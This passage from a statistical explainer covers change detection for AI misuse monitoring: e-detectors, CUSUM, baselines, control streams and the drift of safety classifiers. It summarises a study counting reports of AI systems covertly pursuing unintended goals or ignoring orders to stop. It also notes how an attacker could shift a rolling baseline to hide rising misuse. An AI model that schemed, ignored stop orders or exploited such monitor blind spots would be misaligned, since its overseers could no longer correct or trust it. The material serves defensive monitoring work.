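As with Ville's inequality, the bound is loose because the score usually jumps well past the threshold. In the running example, the true average run length is about 3,400 days for the sum and 5,200 for the maximum, according to the overshoot approximation from the previous section. A provider that trusted the Poisson model completely could lower the thresholds to about 300 for the sum and 190 for the maximum and still average 1,000 days between false alarms. Shin and colleagues regard 1/α as the only reasonable threshold when the stream is not stationary before the change. In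 that case they recommend the sum, which is never slower than the maximum at the same threshold.

An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the provider can again spread its bets over 25, 30 and 40 reports a day by averaging the three sums. On the five days in the table the average is 0.42, 0.27, 10, 226 and 1,619, so the alarm still comes on day five. The provider cannot use the highest of the three sums instead, because a single daily stake would then have to cover three full bets. Taking the highest score over starting days is safe because the bettor places a separate stake for each day.

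After a false alarm, the provider can reset the score to zero and continue monitoring. The proof then applies again from that day, so the expected number of false alarms in n days is at most n/1,000, or about 1.1 in three years.

### A run length or a lifetime guarantee

An average run length of 1,000 days is a weaker guarantee than the 0.1% limit that Ville's inequality puts on a single score's lifetime chance of a false alarm. A monitor with only the first guarantee may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually if it runs forever. If the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000 each day, the chance of at least one is about 63% by day 1,000 and 97% by day 3,650.

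The provider could get the lifetime guarantee for a change detector by making the daily stakes smaller. If the stakes over all days add up to at most 1, the sum of the scores is an e-process and Ville's inequality applies. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) uses stakes proportional to 1/(s · (1 + log s)²) for the score that starts on day s. These shrink only a little faster than 1/s, which is about as slowly as they can shrink and still have a finite total.

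Late changes then take longer to detect. In the running example, the stake on day 365 is about 1/29,000. A score that starts that day has to grow by a factor of 29,000 to reach the value of a full starting stake, which takes about 4.8 days at the raised rate. After ten years the stake is about 1/520,000 and the extra delay is 6.1 days. Even with a threshold of 20 and a lifetime false-alarm probability of 5%, a rise after one year would take about seven days to detect, compared with about four for the ordinary sum.

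Any lifetime guarantee has to divide a fixed false-alarm probability among an unlimited number of days, so the share left for later days shrinks. Saha and Ramdas show that for their detector the additional delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the monitor's age at the time of the change. A provider might accept this slow growth if a false alarm had very serious consequences, such as shutting down the model. For alarms that send a case to investigators, the average run length is the more suitable target.

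### How long detection takes

The speed of a detector depends on how different the stream looks after the change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the new distribution is true. If p0 gives the probability of each daily count before the change and p1 the probability after it,

D = Σ p1(x) · log[p1(x)/p0(x)].

For Poisson counts this works out as D = λ1 · log(λ1/λ0) − (λ1 − λ0). With rates of 20 and 30 it is 30 × 0.405 − 10 = 2.16, the daily growth of the score's logarithm after the rise. The score has to gain a factor equal to the target run length, so the classical approximation to the delay is

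delay ≈ log(average run length) / D.

In the running example this is 6.9/2.16, or about 3.2 days.

Xie and colleagues explain that as the required run length grows, no detector can have a delay much below the formula's value, log(run length)/D. This lower limit holds for both measures of delay they describe. Gary Lorden's is the delay for the worst possible change date and the least favourable counts before it. Moshe Pollak's also uses the worst date, but averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet occurred. CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts both approach the lower limit, and a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

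At a run length of 1,000 days, what the formula leaves out still matters. The sum is always at least as large as the score that started on the day of the change, and that score takes about four days on average to reach the threshold. Shin and colleagues give an upper bound that holds without taking a limit. It adds two terms to the classical formula: the variance of the daily log factor divided by D², and one day. Here the bound is 3.2 + 1.1 + 1, or about 5.2 days. If the provider updates the score after every report but adds a new stake only once a day, the run-length guarantee is still measured in days, and the delay falls to about 3.3 days.

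Statisticians call a fixed daily threshold, such as the earlier one of 36 reports, a Shewhart chart. It is slower on average, but Xie and colleagues mention that, among rules with the same false-alarm rate, it has the highest chance of catching a change on the day it happens. That chance is 16% in the running example. The sum usually starts from near zero, so it needs about 42 reports to reach 1,000 in one day, which happens on only about 2% of days at the raised rate. A provider more worried about a one-day surge than a sustained rise would have reason to keep the daily threshold as well.

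The delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so false alarms can be made much rarer with little extra delay. Going from one false alarm in 1,000 days to one in 10,000 adds about one day. Smaller rises take much longer to detect. Even if the provider bets on exactly the right new rate, the formula gives a delay of 12 days for a rise to 25 reports a day and 71 days for a rise to 22.

### The guarantee and the delay rest on different assumptions

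The run-length proof requires the expected factor given the history to be at most 1 before the change, as in Ville's inequality, but the counts need not be independent or identically distributed. The proof assumes nothing about when the change comes or what follows it, so the guarantee holds even if an attacker watches the stream before choosing when to cause the change.

Shin and colleagues illustrate this with basketball scores. They monitored the point difference in every game the Cleveland Cavaliers played from 2010 to 2018, to detect an improvement after a poor season. The null hypothesis was that the average difference was at most −1. They assumed that no game had a margin above 80 points, but did not assume that the margins followed a particular distribution or had a constant variance. The detector had an average run length of at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons.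 It raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

This freedom does not extend to reports that lead to further reports. Such reports can break the run-length guarantee, just as they can break Ville's inequality.

The delay results require much stronger assumptions. The classical theory that Xie and colleagues review assumes independent counts with one fixed distribution before the change and another after it. Shin and colleagues' bounds on the delay assume that the counts after the change are independent of those before it and that their statistical behaviour then stays the same. The formula that gives 5.2 days also requires the counts after the change to be independent of one another. A slow rise in reports does not satisfy any of these sets of assumptions.

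Even an abrupt rise can violate these assumptions. Suppose a new jailbreak produces an average of either 25 or 35 reports a day, with equal probability, depending on which community picks it up. The overall average after the change is 30, but the daily counts are no longer independent. The provider still bets on 30. At 35 reports a day, the alarm comes after about two days. At 25, the score grows very slowly, and a standard approximation for CUSUM gives a delay of about 17 days. The average of these two delays is more than twice the delay for a steady 30. The false-alarm guarantee is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how many reports the jailbreak produces.

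### Which alarm rules e-detectors can represent

A monitor can have a long average run length and still have a high chance of raising a false alarm early. For example, one that raises a false alarm on its first day with probability one half, and otherwise on day 1,999, has an average run length of 1,000 days.

An e-detector cannot behave like this. Since min(T, N) is at most N, step 3 of the proof also shows that P(T ≤ N) ≤ αN. With a threshold of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1% on the first day and at most 3% in the first 30 days.

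Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, where ARL stands for average run length, works out exactly which alarm rules e-detectors can represent. For a target run length b, they are the rules that satisfy

P(T ≤ σ) ≤ E[σ]/b

for every stopping time σ. Here σ is the day on which an observer stops watching, and the observer may choose it in the light of the data. Any rule with this property is the first crossing of b by some e-detector, and every e-detector produces a rule with this property.

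One of Ramdas's examples shows why the freedom to choose σ matters. A rule raises its false alarm on day 5 or day 15 with equal probability, so its average run length is 10 days. If the observer learns on day one which case applies, they can watch for five days in the first case and stop after one day in the second. They then watch for three days on average and catch a false alarm half the time, although the inequality allows at most 30%. If the observer learns nothing until the alarm, the same rule satisfies the inequality. Whether an alarm rule is valid in this strict sense therefore depends on what the provider knows as well as how often the rule raises false alarms.

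Rules that control only the average run length correspond to a larger class, which Ramdas calls weak e-detectors. These have to satisfy the expected-value condition only when they cross their own thresholds, which can allow faster detection at the start. In one example, the observations follow a normal distribution whose mean may rise by one standard deviation, and the average run length is 100. A rule with a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first observation has a 39% chance of detecting a change already present then, while no ordinary e-detector can exceed 9.2%. However, the rule has to be stricter afterwards, and its worst-case delay is 11.5 observations, compared with 10.8 for a fixed threshold.

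A provider might want that trade on the day of a model release, but weak e-detectors are hard to combine because the average of two need not be a weak e-detector. The representation theorem also has limited practical use. The e-detector it constructs for a given rule is zero until the alarm and b afterwards, so the theorem proves that a suitable score exists but doesn't give the provider a running measure of the evidence.

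### Which changes are detectable at all

A detector can control false alarms perfectly and still have no chance of detecting a particular change. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) determines when this happens for independent observations with one distribution before the change and another after it. Both the null hypothesis and the set of changes the provider wants to detect may contain many possible distributions.

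In this setting a change counts as detectable if the delay becomes a negligible fraction of the run length as the provider demands longer and longer run lengths. The rules must also satisfy P(T ≤ n) ≤ n/b for every fixed day n. Ramdas proves that one family of detectors can handle every change on the provider's list exactly when there is a set of events, possibly infinite, that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each change makes at least one of these events more probable than it is under any distribution in the null hypothesis. Each event must concern a fixed number of observations.

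In the running example, a single event, a day with 29 or more reports, is enough to detect any rise above the baseline rate of 20. Under the baseline, this happens on 3.4% of days. Any higher Poisson rate makes it more probable, and a rate of 30 raises the probability to about 60%. Small rises take a long time to detect.

If the provider is instead unsure of its baseline and treats any average up to 25 reports a day as normal, the null hypothesis still holds after a rise from 20 to 24. No event can then distinguish the stream after the rise from a normal one, and the expected time from the rise to an alarm is at least the average run length of 1,000 days. The higher limit protects against false alarms, but the provider can't rely on the detector to catch real rises that stay within it.

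When a change is detectable, the best possible delay is again log(run length) divided by a growth rate. This rate, which Ramdas writes as Γ, is the fastest growth a bettor can achieve after the change with bets that are fair or unfavourable under every distribution in the null hypothesis. With a single baseline of 20 and a new rate of 30, Γ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, 2.16. If Γ is zero, the delay is at least half the run length, or at least the full run length for an e-detector.

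For some sets of changes, a detector built for any one change can find it, but no single detector can find them all. Ramdas gives an example with observations that take a continuous range of values. This problem cannot arise with daily counts, which are whole numbers. For counts, one e-detector can achieve the best rate for every detectable change. This result holds in the limit of long run lengths, and convergence may be slower for some changes than for others.

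This theory needs the additional limit on early false alarms. Ramdas constructs a case in which Γ is zero and the average run length is as long as required, yet the worst-case delay is at most two observations. Without the limit, a rule can achieve a short delay by allowing early false alarms and still reach the required average run length through rare, extremely long waits.

### Combining several categories of misuse

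So far the running example has treated all reports as one stream, but a real provider separates fraud, computer break-ins, weapons and child exploitation. A rise in only one of these categories can be hard to detect in the total. The category counts also depend on each other, because the same account may be flagged for both fraud and a break-in, and a new jailbreak can raise several counts at once.

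Shin and colleagues' result about averages applies here too, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the quantities are dependent. The provider can run one e-detector per category, average them, and raise the alarm when the average reaches 1,000. The average run length is still at least 1,000 days, and the provider need not model how the categories are related.

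Suppose the 20 daily reports consist of 5 in each of four categories, and the provider runs five e-detectors. Four monitor one category each and bet on a rise from 5 to 15 reports a day. The fifth monitors the total and bets on a rise from 20 to 30. The fifth depends on the other four because its count is the sum of theirs. A single e-detector has to reach 5,000 to bring the average of the five to 1,000 by itself.

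If all ten extra reports fall into one category, the divergence for that category is 15 × log 3 − 10, or 6.5, three times that of the total. The classical formula gives a delay of 1.3 days, compared with 3.2 for a monitor that watches only the total. If the extra reports are spread evenly, each category rises only to 7.5 and all four category scores tend to shrink. The fifth e-detector, which watches the total, then raises the alarm after about 3.9 days. Compared with watching only the total, averaging detects an even rise 0.7 days later and a concentrated one about two days earlier. A provider that worried most about weapons could give that category a larger stake, as long as it fixed the stakes in advance.

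Multiplying the scores would gather evidence faster, but it requires the categories to be independent given the history. If every conversation with a fraud flag also gets a break-in flag, the two counts are always the same. Each factor still has an expected value of 1 under the baseline, but their product has an expected value of e^20, almost 500 million.

Averaging requires each category's expected factor to be at most 1 given the history of all the categories, because the combined alarm depends on all of them. Suppose fraud reports look like independent Poisson counts when the provider examines them separately, but a busy day for break-in reports tends to be followed by a busy day for fraud reports. The fraud score is then valid on its own, but in the combined monitor the history includes yesterday's break-in count, which on some mornings raises the expected fraud factor above 1. This is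 the same problem as in Ramdas's example of the observer who learns on day one when the alarm will come. The provider can repair the fraud score by using yesterday's break-in count when it sets the expected number of fraud reports.

A combined alarm also does not show which category has risen. The individual scores are a guide, but choosing the highest one after the alarm carries no error guarantee of its own. One alternative is to control the share of mistakes among the categories that the provider singles out. Yao, Sun and Gang (2025), in *Safe, Always-Valid Alpha-Investing Rules For Doubly Sequential Online Inference*, develop a method of this kind for companies that run many two-option experiments at once. At each decision time, the experimenter can choose one of the options, collect more data or drop the experiment, and the method limits the expected proportion of wrong choices among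 those made so far. It tests for fixed differences between two options, not changes over time, so a misuse team would have to adapt it before using it to decide which categories to investigate.

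## Setting the baseline when traffic and reporting change

So far, the provider has had a known, constant baseline of 20 reports a day. Suppose the model's traffic doubles while misuse per user stays the same, so that about 40 reports arrive each day. A day with 40 reports multiplies the score by e^(−10) · 1.5^40, or about 500, so the detector passes its threshold of 1,000 in about two days. Reports really do average more than 20 a day now, but users are no more likely to misuse the model than before.

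### How a fixed baseline fails

Traffic can also grow more gradually. If it grows by 5% a month and reports grow in proportion, reports reach 24 a day in under four months and 30 a day in a little over eight.

Weekly cycles cause false alarms even when reports are not growing. In the earlier stream, which averages 20 reports a day over the week but 24 on weekdays, the expected factor on each weekday is e^2, or about 7.4, but the guarantee requires it to be at most 1. In about one week out of 30, at least 141 reports arrive between Monday and Friday, which is enough to take a score that started on Monday past 1,000. The provider would therefore get a false alarm at least once every 30 weeks or so, instead of once in 1,000 days.

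Other changes happen overnight. A new model attracts people who want to test its limits, and its different writing style can shift the classifier's scores. A retrained classifier or a revised usage policy changes what the provider records as a report. Press attention increases complaints from users. If three of the 20 daily reports are complaints, and a news story raises these to 13 a day for a week, the total rises to 30, as it would with a new jailbreak.

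The provider could recompute the baseline every morning as the average of the past 30 days. The baseline would then follow growth in both traffic and misuse. If misuse rises by 5% a month, the rolling average trails it by only about 2.5%, so misuse could double in 14 months without an alarm. Attackers could use this to shift the baseline.

### A rate per unit of traffic

A better repair is to fix a rate of reports per session and let the baseline follow the number of sessions. In the running example the classifier checks 40,000 sessions a day, so the rate r is 0.0005. If day t has n_t sessions and x_t reports, the factor for a 50% rise becomes

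L_t = e^(−0.5 · r · n_t) · 1.5^(x_t).

When traffic doubles to 80,000 sessions, the baseline is 40, and a day with 40 reports multiplies the score by 0.023. The provider must choose r before the day begins but can collect the traffic figure that evening, along with the count. The bet is fair for every possible amount of traffic, so it is fair overall.

Lindon and Kallus prove the continuous version. Their baseline can vary from minute to minute, so a provider can account for nights, weekends and holidays without changing the method. Their test also eventually detects any lasting difference in the average rate, even if the true pattern over time is not a fixed multiple of the baseline. However, the test assumes that the provider knows the baseline exactly and that the counts are Poisson and independent from one period to the next.

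The traffic-adjusted baseline also assumes that every session is equally likely to be flagged. Suppose the classifier flags 0.23% of the 4,000 creative-writing sessions each day and 0.03% of the other 36,000, which gives 9.2 + 10.8 = 20 reports. If creative writing grows to 8,000 sessions and everything else shrinks to 32,000, total traffic stays the same but the expected count rises to 28. The provider can correct for this by setting a rate for each type of session and adding up the expected counts, as long as it can sort sessions reliably. When the classifier changes, the provider can run the old and new versions on the same traffic for a few weeks and use the results to set new rates.

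Dividing by traffic also changes the null hypothesis, which is now that misuse per session has not risen. If users and harmful sessions both double, that counts as normal. This is reasonable for detecting a new jailbreak, but a provider that wants to know its model's total harm also needs to track the raw count.

### Errors in the estimated baseline

The proof of the guarantee treats the rate r as exact, but r is estimated from past data. Suppose the true average is 20 reports a day, but the provider believes it is b and bets on a rise to 1.5b. The expected daily factor is then e^(0.5 · (20 − b)), which is 1.65 when b = 19. After 14 days the expected value of a single score is about 1,100, so Ville's inequality no longer limits the chance of reaching 1,000.

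The actual increase in false alarms is smaller, because the typical score still falls while nothing has changed. The table gives the average run length of CUSUM, calculated with the same overshoot approximation as before, and the delay after a rise to 30, calculated with the classical formula.

| Assumed baseline | Average run length | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | about 210 days | 2.2 days |
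| 19 | about 1,000 days | 2.6 days |
| 20 (correct) | about 5,200 days | 3.2 days |
| 21 | about 29,000 days | 4.2 days |

An error of 5% uses up the safety margin from the overshoot, and an error of 10% causes a false alarm every seven months. If the provider averages 30 days of independent Poisson counts, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.82 and is at least 5% too low (19 or lower) about one time in nine. With 100 days, this happens about one time in 80. Clustered reports make the estimate less precise.

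The provider can protect the guarantee by using the upper end of a confidence interval as the baseline. After 30 days averaging 20 reports a day, the upper end of a 95% interval is about 21.6. The expected factor is then at most 1 unless the true baseline is above 21.6, which has a probability of about 2.5%. Detecting a rise takes about five days instead of three.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured this effect with a betting test on the scores of four safety classifiers. In simulated streams of 500 unchanged prompts, the test raised a false alarm in 0.0–0.8% of runs when it used the true mean score, 1.0–4.5% when it used a mean estimated from 500 prompts, and 0.2–2.2% when it used a mean estimated from 2,000. All of these rates are below the nominal 5%, but the streams were short. The effect of a wrong baseline builds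 up over time, and a deployed monitor may run for years.

### Comparison with a control stream

The provider can avoid estimating the baseline if it has a second stream that outside influences affect in the same way as the first. Lindon and Malek borrow an example from Abraham Wald, who wanted to know whether a modified gun was more accurate than the original. Gusts of wind change the chance of a hit from one shot to the next. If a tester fires both guns at the same moment, the wind affects both equally, so the tester can compare the number of hits from each without knowing anything about the wind.

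For reports, suppose the monitored stream arrives at rate a · λ(t) and the control stream at rate c · λ(t), where λ(t) stands for traffic, the time of day and anything else they share. If both are Poisson and independent of each other, the probability that the next report comes from the monitored stream is

a · λ(t) / [a · λ(t) + c · λ(t)] = a / (a + c).

The test uses only which stream each report belongs to, not when it arrives, so the shared rate cancels and the problem becomes a series of coin tosses with a known probability.

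Suppose the provider monitors jailbreak reports and uses spam reports as a control, with 20 of each a day. Under the null hypothesis, each new report is equally likely to be of either kind, and this remains true if traffic doubles and both rise to 40. If a new jailbreak raises jailbreak reports to 30 a day while spam reports stay at 20, jailbreak reports become 60% of the total. The right bet is then the same as for the biased coin earlier, multiplying the score by 1.2 for a jailbreak report and by 0.8 for a spam report. The logarithm of the score grows by 1.01 a day and the delay is about 6.9 days, compared with 2.16 a day and 3.2 days when the provider knows the baseline. A larger control stream of 200 spam reports a day reduces the delay to about 3.6 days.

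The control stream has to respond to traffic and press attention as the monitored stream does, but not to the misuse being monitored. If the jailbreak also helps spammers and both streams rise by half, jailbreak reports stay at 50% of the total and the test detects nothing. If the spam classifier breaks down, the share of jailbreak reports rises and the test raises an alarm even though those reports have not changed. The two streams may also follow different weekly patterns.

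Random assignment gives the most trustworthy control. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) explains that Netflix's canary tests randomly select both the group that gets the new software and the comparison group, so a difference between them must come from the software. An AI provider could release a new model in the same way, but misuse reports are rare, so detecting a rise takes longer when a group is small. If 10% of users get a model that produces 50% more reports per user, the groups produce 3 and 18 reports a day, and detection takes about 36 days. With half of all users in each group, it takes about 14 days. The comparison detects only differences between the two models, so it misses a jailbreak that works equally well on both. Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions because a change can make the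 worst cases worse without moving the average. A count of reports can also miss such a change, because it ignores how serious each report is.

Assuming a constant rate is risky, as Lindon and Malek found when they analysed a Netflix experiment with two versions of a sign-up page. They first assumed that each version's success rate was constant and computed a series of confidence intervals that should all have contained the true rate, but after a while no single value lay in all of them. When they assumed only that the ratio of the two rates was constant, the contradiction disappeared, and the test could identify the better version after about one week instead of the nine that the fixed-length experiment took. In another case, counts of successful video starts revealed, in less than a second, a bug affecting about 60% of devices. Lindon and Kallus used customer support calls, which are closer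 to misuse reports, and almost immediately detected a bug that crashed playback on Android devices. Their two-stream score grows at the same long-run rate as the test of shares and also provides running estimates for each stream.

### Testing exchangeability

Without a control stream, the provider can compare new observations with earlier ones by rank. A conformal test martingale is the score from betting against exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. It doesn't require a known baseline or a Poisson distribution.

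Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, build it in two steps. First, each observation gets a number a_i, which may be the count itself, a classifier's score or the error of a prediction. The p-value of observation n is its rank among the first n observations, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

p_n = [number of i with a_i < a_n + θ_n · (number of i with a_i = a_n)] / n,

where i runs from 1 to n and θ_n is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the daily counts are 18, 23, 20 and 31, three of them are below the fourth and one, the fourth itself, is equal to it. The p-value on day four is therefore (3 + θ)/4, somewhere between 0.75 and 1. As long as the observations are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the data.

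In the second step a bettor bets that the p-values are not spread evenly. The simplest bet multiplies the score by

1 + ε · (p_n − 0.5),

where ε = 1 bets on high ranks, ε = −1 on low ranks and ε = 0 places no bet. The average of this factor over evenly spread p-values is 1, so the bet is fair. Vovk and colleagues divide the stake equally among the three values of ε and, before every bet, pool 1% of the money and share it out equally again, so that the bettor can change direction later. The score is a test martingale and Ville's inequality applies. They also build CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions, with the same guarantee on the average run length as in the previous section.

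This bet suits long streams of individual scores better than daily counts. Its factor never exceeds 1.5, so the score takes at least 18 days to reach 1,000, even if every day's count is a record high. The power martingale is more aggressive. Its factor is κ · q^(κ−1), where q is a p-value that is small for high counts and κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.3, a q of 0.01 multiplies the score by 7.5 and a q of 0.5 roughly halves it.

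The choice of a_i does not affect the false-alarm guarantee, but it has a large effect on how quickly the method detects a change. Vovk and colleagues trained prediction models on white wines and then switched the stream to red ones. The median delay ranged from 27 to 721 wines, depending on the model, the number they ranked and the alarm rule. In some runs the score stopped growing after several hundred red wines, because the method was by then ranking each new wine against a record that included those reds. If a provider leaves an alarm unattended, the evidence may stop growing for the same reason.

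A conformal test that assumes exchangeable counts doesn't need a known baseline, but the baseline must stay constant. Growth and weekly cycles make some orderings of the counts more probable than others, and the test will eventually detect them as changes. Ranking classifier scores session by session removes the effect of traffic volume, because doubling the number of sessions of the same kind doesn't change the distribution of scores. Ranking Mondays only against Mondays removes the weekly cycle. Dependence between successive observations, as when one report leads to others, is a further difficulty.

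Many practical systems compare new observations with a fixed reference set instead of the whole record, which weakens the guarantee. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain that the p-values are correct on average over all the reference sets the provider might have collected, but not necessarily for the one it did collect. Ville's inequality needs p-values that are valid given everything that came before, including the reference set.

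Suppose 4% of ordinary sessions score above some level, but only 3% do in a reference set of 500. An error at least that large has roughly a 15% chance of occurring. Every future session then looks slightly more suspicious than it should, and a bettor who happens to bet on this difference reaches a score of 1,000 after about 4,400 sessions, which takes less than three hours at 40,000 sessions a day.

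### Weighting the comparison

When the provider knows that its mix of traffic has changed, it can give more weight to the reference observations that resemble today's traffic. In the creative-writing example, the share of creative sessions rose from 10% to 20%, so each creative session in the reference set would get a weight of 2, and each of the others a weight of 80/90, or about 0.89. The provider then computes a weighted p-value by adding up these weights instead of counting observations.

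Hennhöfer and colleagues give three conditions for this. The weight must be the true ratio of how common a kind of session is now to how common it was in the reference data. Normal behaviour within each kind of session must not have changed. Every kind of session that appears now must also appear in the reference data, since no weight can make up for missing data. If the provider estimates the weights, the p-values are no longer exactly valid.

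WATCH, which Prinster and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds a test martingale from weighted p-values. Leong describes the method as detecting change points and adapting online when the mix of inputs shifts. It is meant to avoid raising an alarm when a familiar kind of traffic becomes more common, while still being able to raise one when something changes within that kind of traffic.

The weakest step is estimating the weights. Leong tried the usual method, which trains a simple model to distinguish old inputs from new ones and converts its output into weights. The inputs were the classifiers' internal representations, with 768 to 4,096 numbers for each prompt. For three of the four classifiers, the model separated old from new perfectly, so every reference prompt got the minimum weight. Equal weights have the same effect as no weighting, and the failure produced no warning.

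Compressing the representations to 32 numbers helped. Leong used the weights to build sets of labels that should contain the right label 90% of the time. On jailbreak prompts, the share of sets that contained it rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and from 69.0% to 89.5% for Google's ShieldGemma. In these tests the reference prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful. Weighting is not designed to correct that kind of change, so the percentages do not reliably predict results for a real shift in traffic.

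### Safety classifiers on mixed traffic

Leong's main experiment used a simpler monitor that has no anytime-valid guarantee. It compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream, and raises an alarm when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, exceeds a threshold. Leong set the threshold using 50 streams without a change.

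The experiment had 800 runs, combining four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish or known jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm in every run. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and there was no alarm on a parallel stream without the change, which happened in 86.8% of runs. With the shorter window, the alarm came 39.7 prompts after the change on average. False-alarm rates on the unchanged streams ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% depending on the classifier. These rates may be too low, because the streams used to set the thresholds came from the same pool of prompts.

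The changes in this experiment were much larger than those a provider expects. Harmful prompts went from none to most of the stream, while the jailbreak in the running example raises flags from 5 to 7.5 in every 10,000 sessions. In simulations of smaller changes, the monitor detected the change in 80% of runs only when about 20% of the stream was different. CUSUM reached the same detection rate when 4% was different, after about 930 prompts. The monitor also responds to any unfamiliar text. In one of the five conditions, it raised alarms even though Leong's software had cut the prompts so short that two thirds of them contained only harmless text.

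Ordinary variety in traffic was enough to cause false alarms. Leong ran 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and conversations with several turns, through one classifier. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Creative writing contributed most to the increase. Leong removed the 62% of creative prompts that the classifier had rated unsafe, but the scores of the rest still differed from the reference. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%, but this works only while the mix stays the same, so the next change in the user base would require another recalibration. It is unclear whether CUSUM handles varied traffic better, because it raised false alarms in every stream in one run and another run showed almost no effect.

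Leong also tested a version of the power martingale with a fixed reference set of 500 scores. It raised false alarms in at most 1.0% of unchanged streams and needed no separate threshold for each classifier. However, Leong drew those streams from the same 500 scores, so the test did not measure how the martingale behaves when the reference set is unrepresentative.

### Delay, exposure and press attention

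Reports from people often arrive late. A steady delay slows detection but doesn't weaken the false-alarm guarantee, because arrivals still average 20 a day when misuse is at its baseline. Suppose half of all reports arrive on the day of the misuse and the rest are spread evenly over the next ten days. When misuse jumps by 50%, the average count rises to 25 on the first day and doesn't reach 30 until the eleventh, so the alarm comes after about eight days instead of three. An unsteady delay is worse because it can cause false alarms. If a support team clears a backlog of 60 complaints in one day, the monitor receives 80 reports and raises an alarm even though misuse hasn't increased.

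Public-health agencies have long dealt with late and uneven reports of disease. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, apply the agencies' methods to the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws largely on news coverage. They first estimate how long reports usually take to arrive and use this to fill in the incomplete counts for recent months. They then divide the monthly counts by a measure of how much people use the technology. Finally, they use a regression to remove the part of the count that moves with media attention.

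The researchers' data on self-driving cars cover 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. The average reporting delay was 170 days, and 57% of the months had no incidents. A monitor using such data would detect a rise about half a year late, however good its statistical method. The researchers had an excellent measure of usage for self-driving cars, because companies report the miles driven autonomously to California. Deepfakes have no comparable measure, so they counted the stars that users had given to eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halved each star's value every 24 months. A provider that knows its own session counts can measure usage much better than this.

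One correction for media attention used Google searches for the word "deepfake". This can remove real changes as well as false ones, because a wave of deepfake fraud also makes people search for the term. Similarly, a jailbreak that spreads through the news raises both complaints and misuse, so a provider that subtracts everything associated with press coverage would subtract part of the misuse too. Separate scores for classifier flags and complaints are safer, since a news story alone should have little effect on how the classifier scores a given conversation.

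Abraham and colleagues conclude that corrections of this kind are not enough to measure risk. They recommend that expert panels use the corrected figures to place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated".

### Rises that may come from reporting

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) illustrates how much comparison series can establish. The researchers searched the social network X for posts in which users shared evidence of scheming, meaning that an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend. They also included related behaviour, such as an AI agent ignoring an order to stop. A language model scored the posts, and the researchers merged those about the same event. This left 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, with 65 in the first month and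 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase.

The researchers compared this with two other series from the same network. Posts that a first, looser filter had marked as possibly about scheming rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold. If incidents had grown only as fast as the posts about scheming, there would have been about 111 in the last month. General growth in discussion is therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, by the same reasoning as in the control-stream test.

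They also tested the daily counts, which averaged 2.0 in the first month and 10.0 in the last. A rank test comparing the two months gave a p-value of 5.2 × 10⁻¹². A Poisson regression that adjusted for both comparison series still found an upward trend, with a p-value of 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. When the researchers allowed the counts to vary more than a Poisson model permits, the trend remained, but its p-value rose to 0.006. The evidence became far weaker even though the variation was only moderately high, at 1.8 times the Poisson level.

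None of these tests can distinguish a rise in scheming from a change in who posts good evidence of it. Coding agents spread quickly in those months, and their users tend to post screenshots of what went wrong. That would increase well-documented incidents much faster than general complaints. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that wider use of agents or changed reporting habits could explain part of the increase.

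Amazon's scan of its training material, a change in reporting, produced most of the 2025 rise in reports of AI-related child abuse material to NCMEC. Dividing the number of reports by user traffic would not have corrected for this, because the material did not come from users of a model. A control stream would not have helped either, because the scan added reports to only one category.

With a separate baseline for each company, Amazon's new scan would have appeared as a change in one source's practice. The monitor could have excluded Amazon's reports until there were enough to set a new baseline, and kept testing the rest. Reports from the other companies also rose, and we would still need to know whether each company found more abuse or only started looking in more places.

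## Reports that arrive in clusters

A correct baseline gives the expected number of reports per day, but not how much the daily count will vary around it. The Poisson model sets the variance equal to the mean, which is accurate only if each report has its own cause. One user who rewords a refused request fifty times can produce fifty flags in an hour, and so can fifty strangers who copy the same prompt from a forum. A news story can bring a week's worth of complaints in a day. The average may still be 20 reports a day, but with more quiet days and more very busy ones than a Poisson model predicts.

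The examples below assume that each burst begins and ends within one day, so counts on different days are independent. Bursts that last several days cause additional problems, because one day's count then helps predict the next day's.

### Two models of clustered counts

Counts are overdispersed if their variance is larger than their mean. Weiß (2023), in *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity*, calls overdispersion the most common way real counts depart from a Poisson model.

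In a compound Poisson model, the number of clusters in a day is a Poisson count with mean λ, and each cluster contains a random number S of reports. The daily total has mean λ · E[S] and variance λ · E[S²]. With an average of four clusters a day and exactly five reports in each, the mean is 20 and the variance is 4 × 25 = 100.

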